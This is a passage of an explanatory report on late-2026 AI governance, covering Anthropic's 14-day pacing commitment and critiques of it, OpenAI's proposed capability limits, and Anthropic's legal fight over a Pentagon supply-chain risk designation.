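On November 30, 2026, both companies published more specific plans. In what it called an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

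Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He considers a case in which Claude takes six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. So by Amodei's reckoning, the voluntary version would provide only a small part of the time needed.

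Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but the shares would probably not have risen if investors thought the company had just given up much of its lead.

One advantage of the new promise over the old pause commitment is that an evaluator inside the company can count 14 days far more easily than judge whether a risk is "acceptable". But Anthropic could still argue about when training ended or which models advance the state of the art.

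Amodei also wrote that pausing AI altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position was less favorable to a pause than that of the June essay, which had treated a verified joint pause as an option worth creating.

OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which is much easier to compare than opinions about whether AGI is near. But according to Constantin, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

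### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also punish a company for keeping a limit. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the American military could use Claude. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company's products from defense work.

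The government did this under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each designation. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

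The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. Elected governments normally decide how their armed forces operate, and a commander would not want to depend on a supplier that might withdraw a tool mid-operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another supplier. It went further by designating Anthropic a security risk, which warned other suppliers that they might be punished for a similar refusal.

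In the formula G < pL + R, G is the gain from breaking a limit, which includes escaping such a penalty. Anthropic has so far accepted the penalty, which is better evidence of commitment than a promise nobody has challenged. It could also afford to, since it raised tens of billions of dollars in its stock market listing less than two months after losing in the appeals court. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts might have had to give in.

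Neither Anthropic's refusal nor Google's weapons pledge kept advanced AI out of the military. OpenAI has its own contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed it. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect developers that have never argued with the Pentagon. A company needs to keep some influence over its models to enforce limits on how customers use them, and the government can now cite that influence as a reason not to trust the company.
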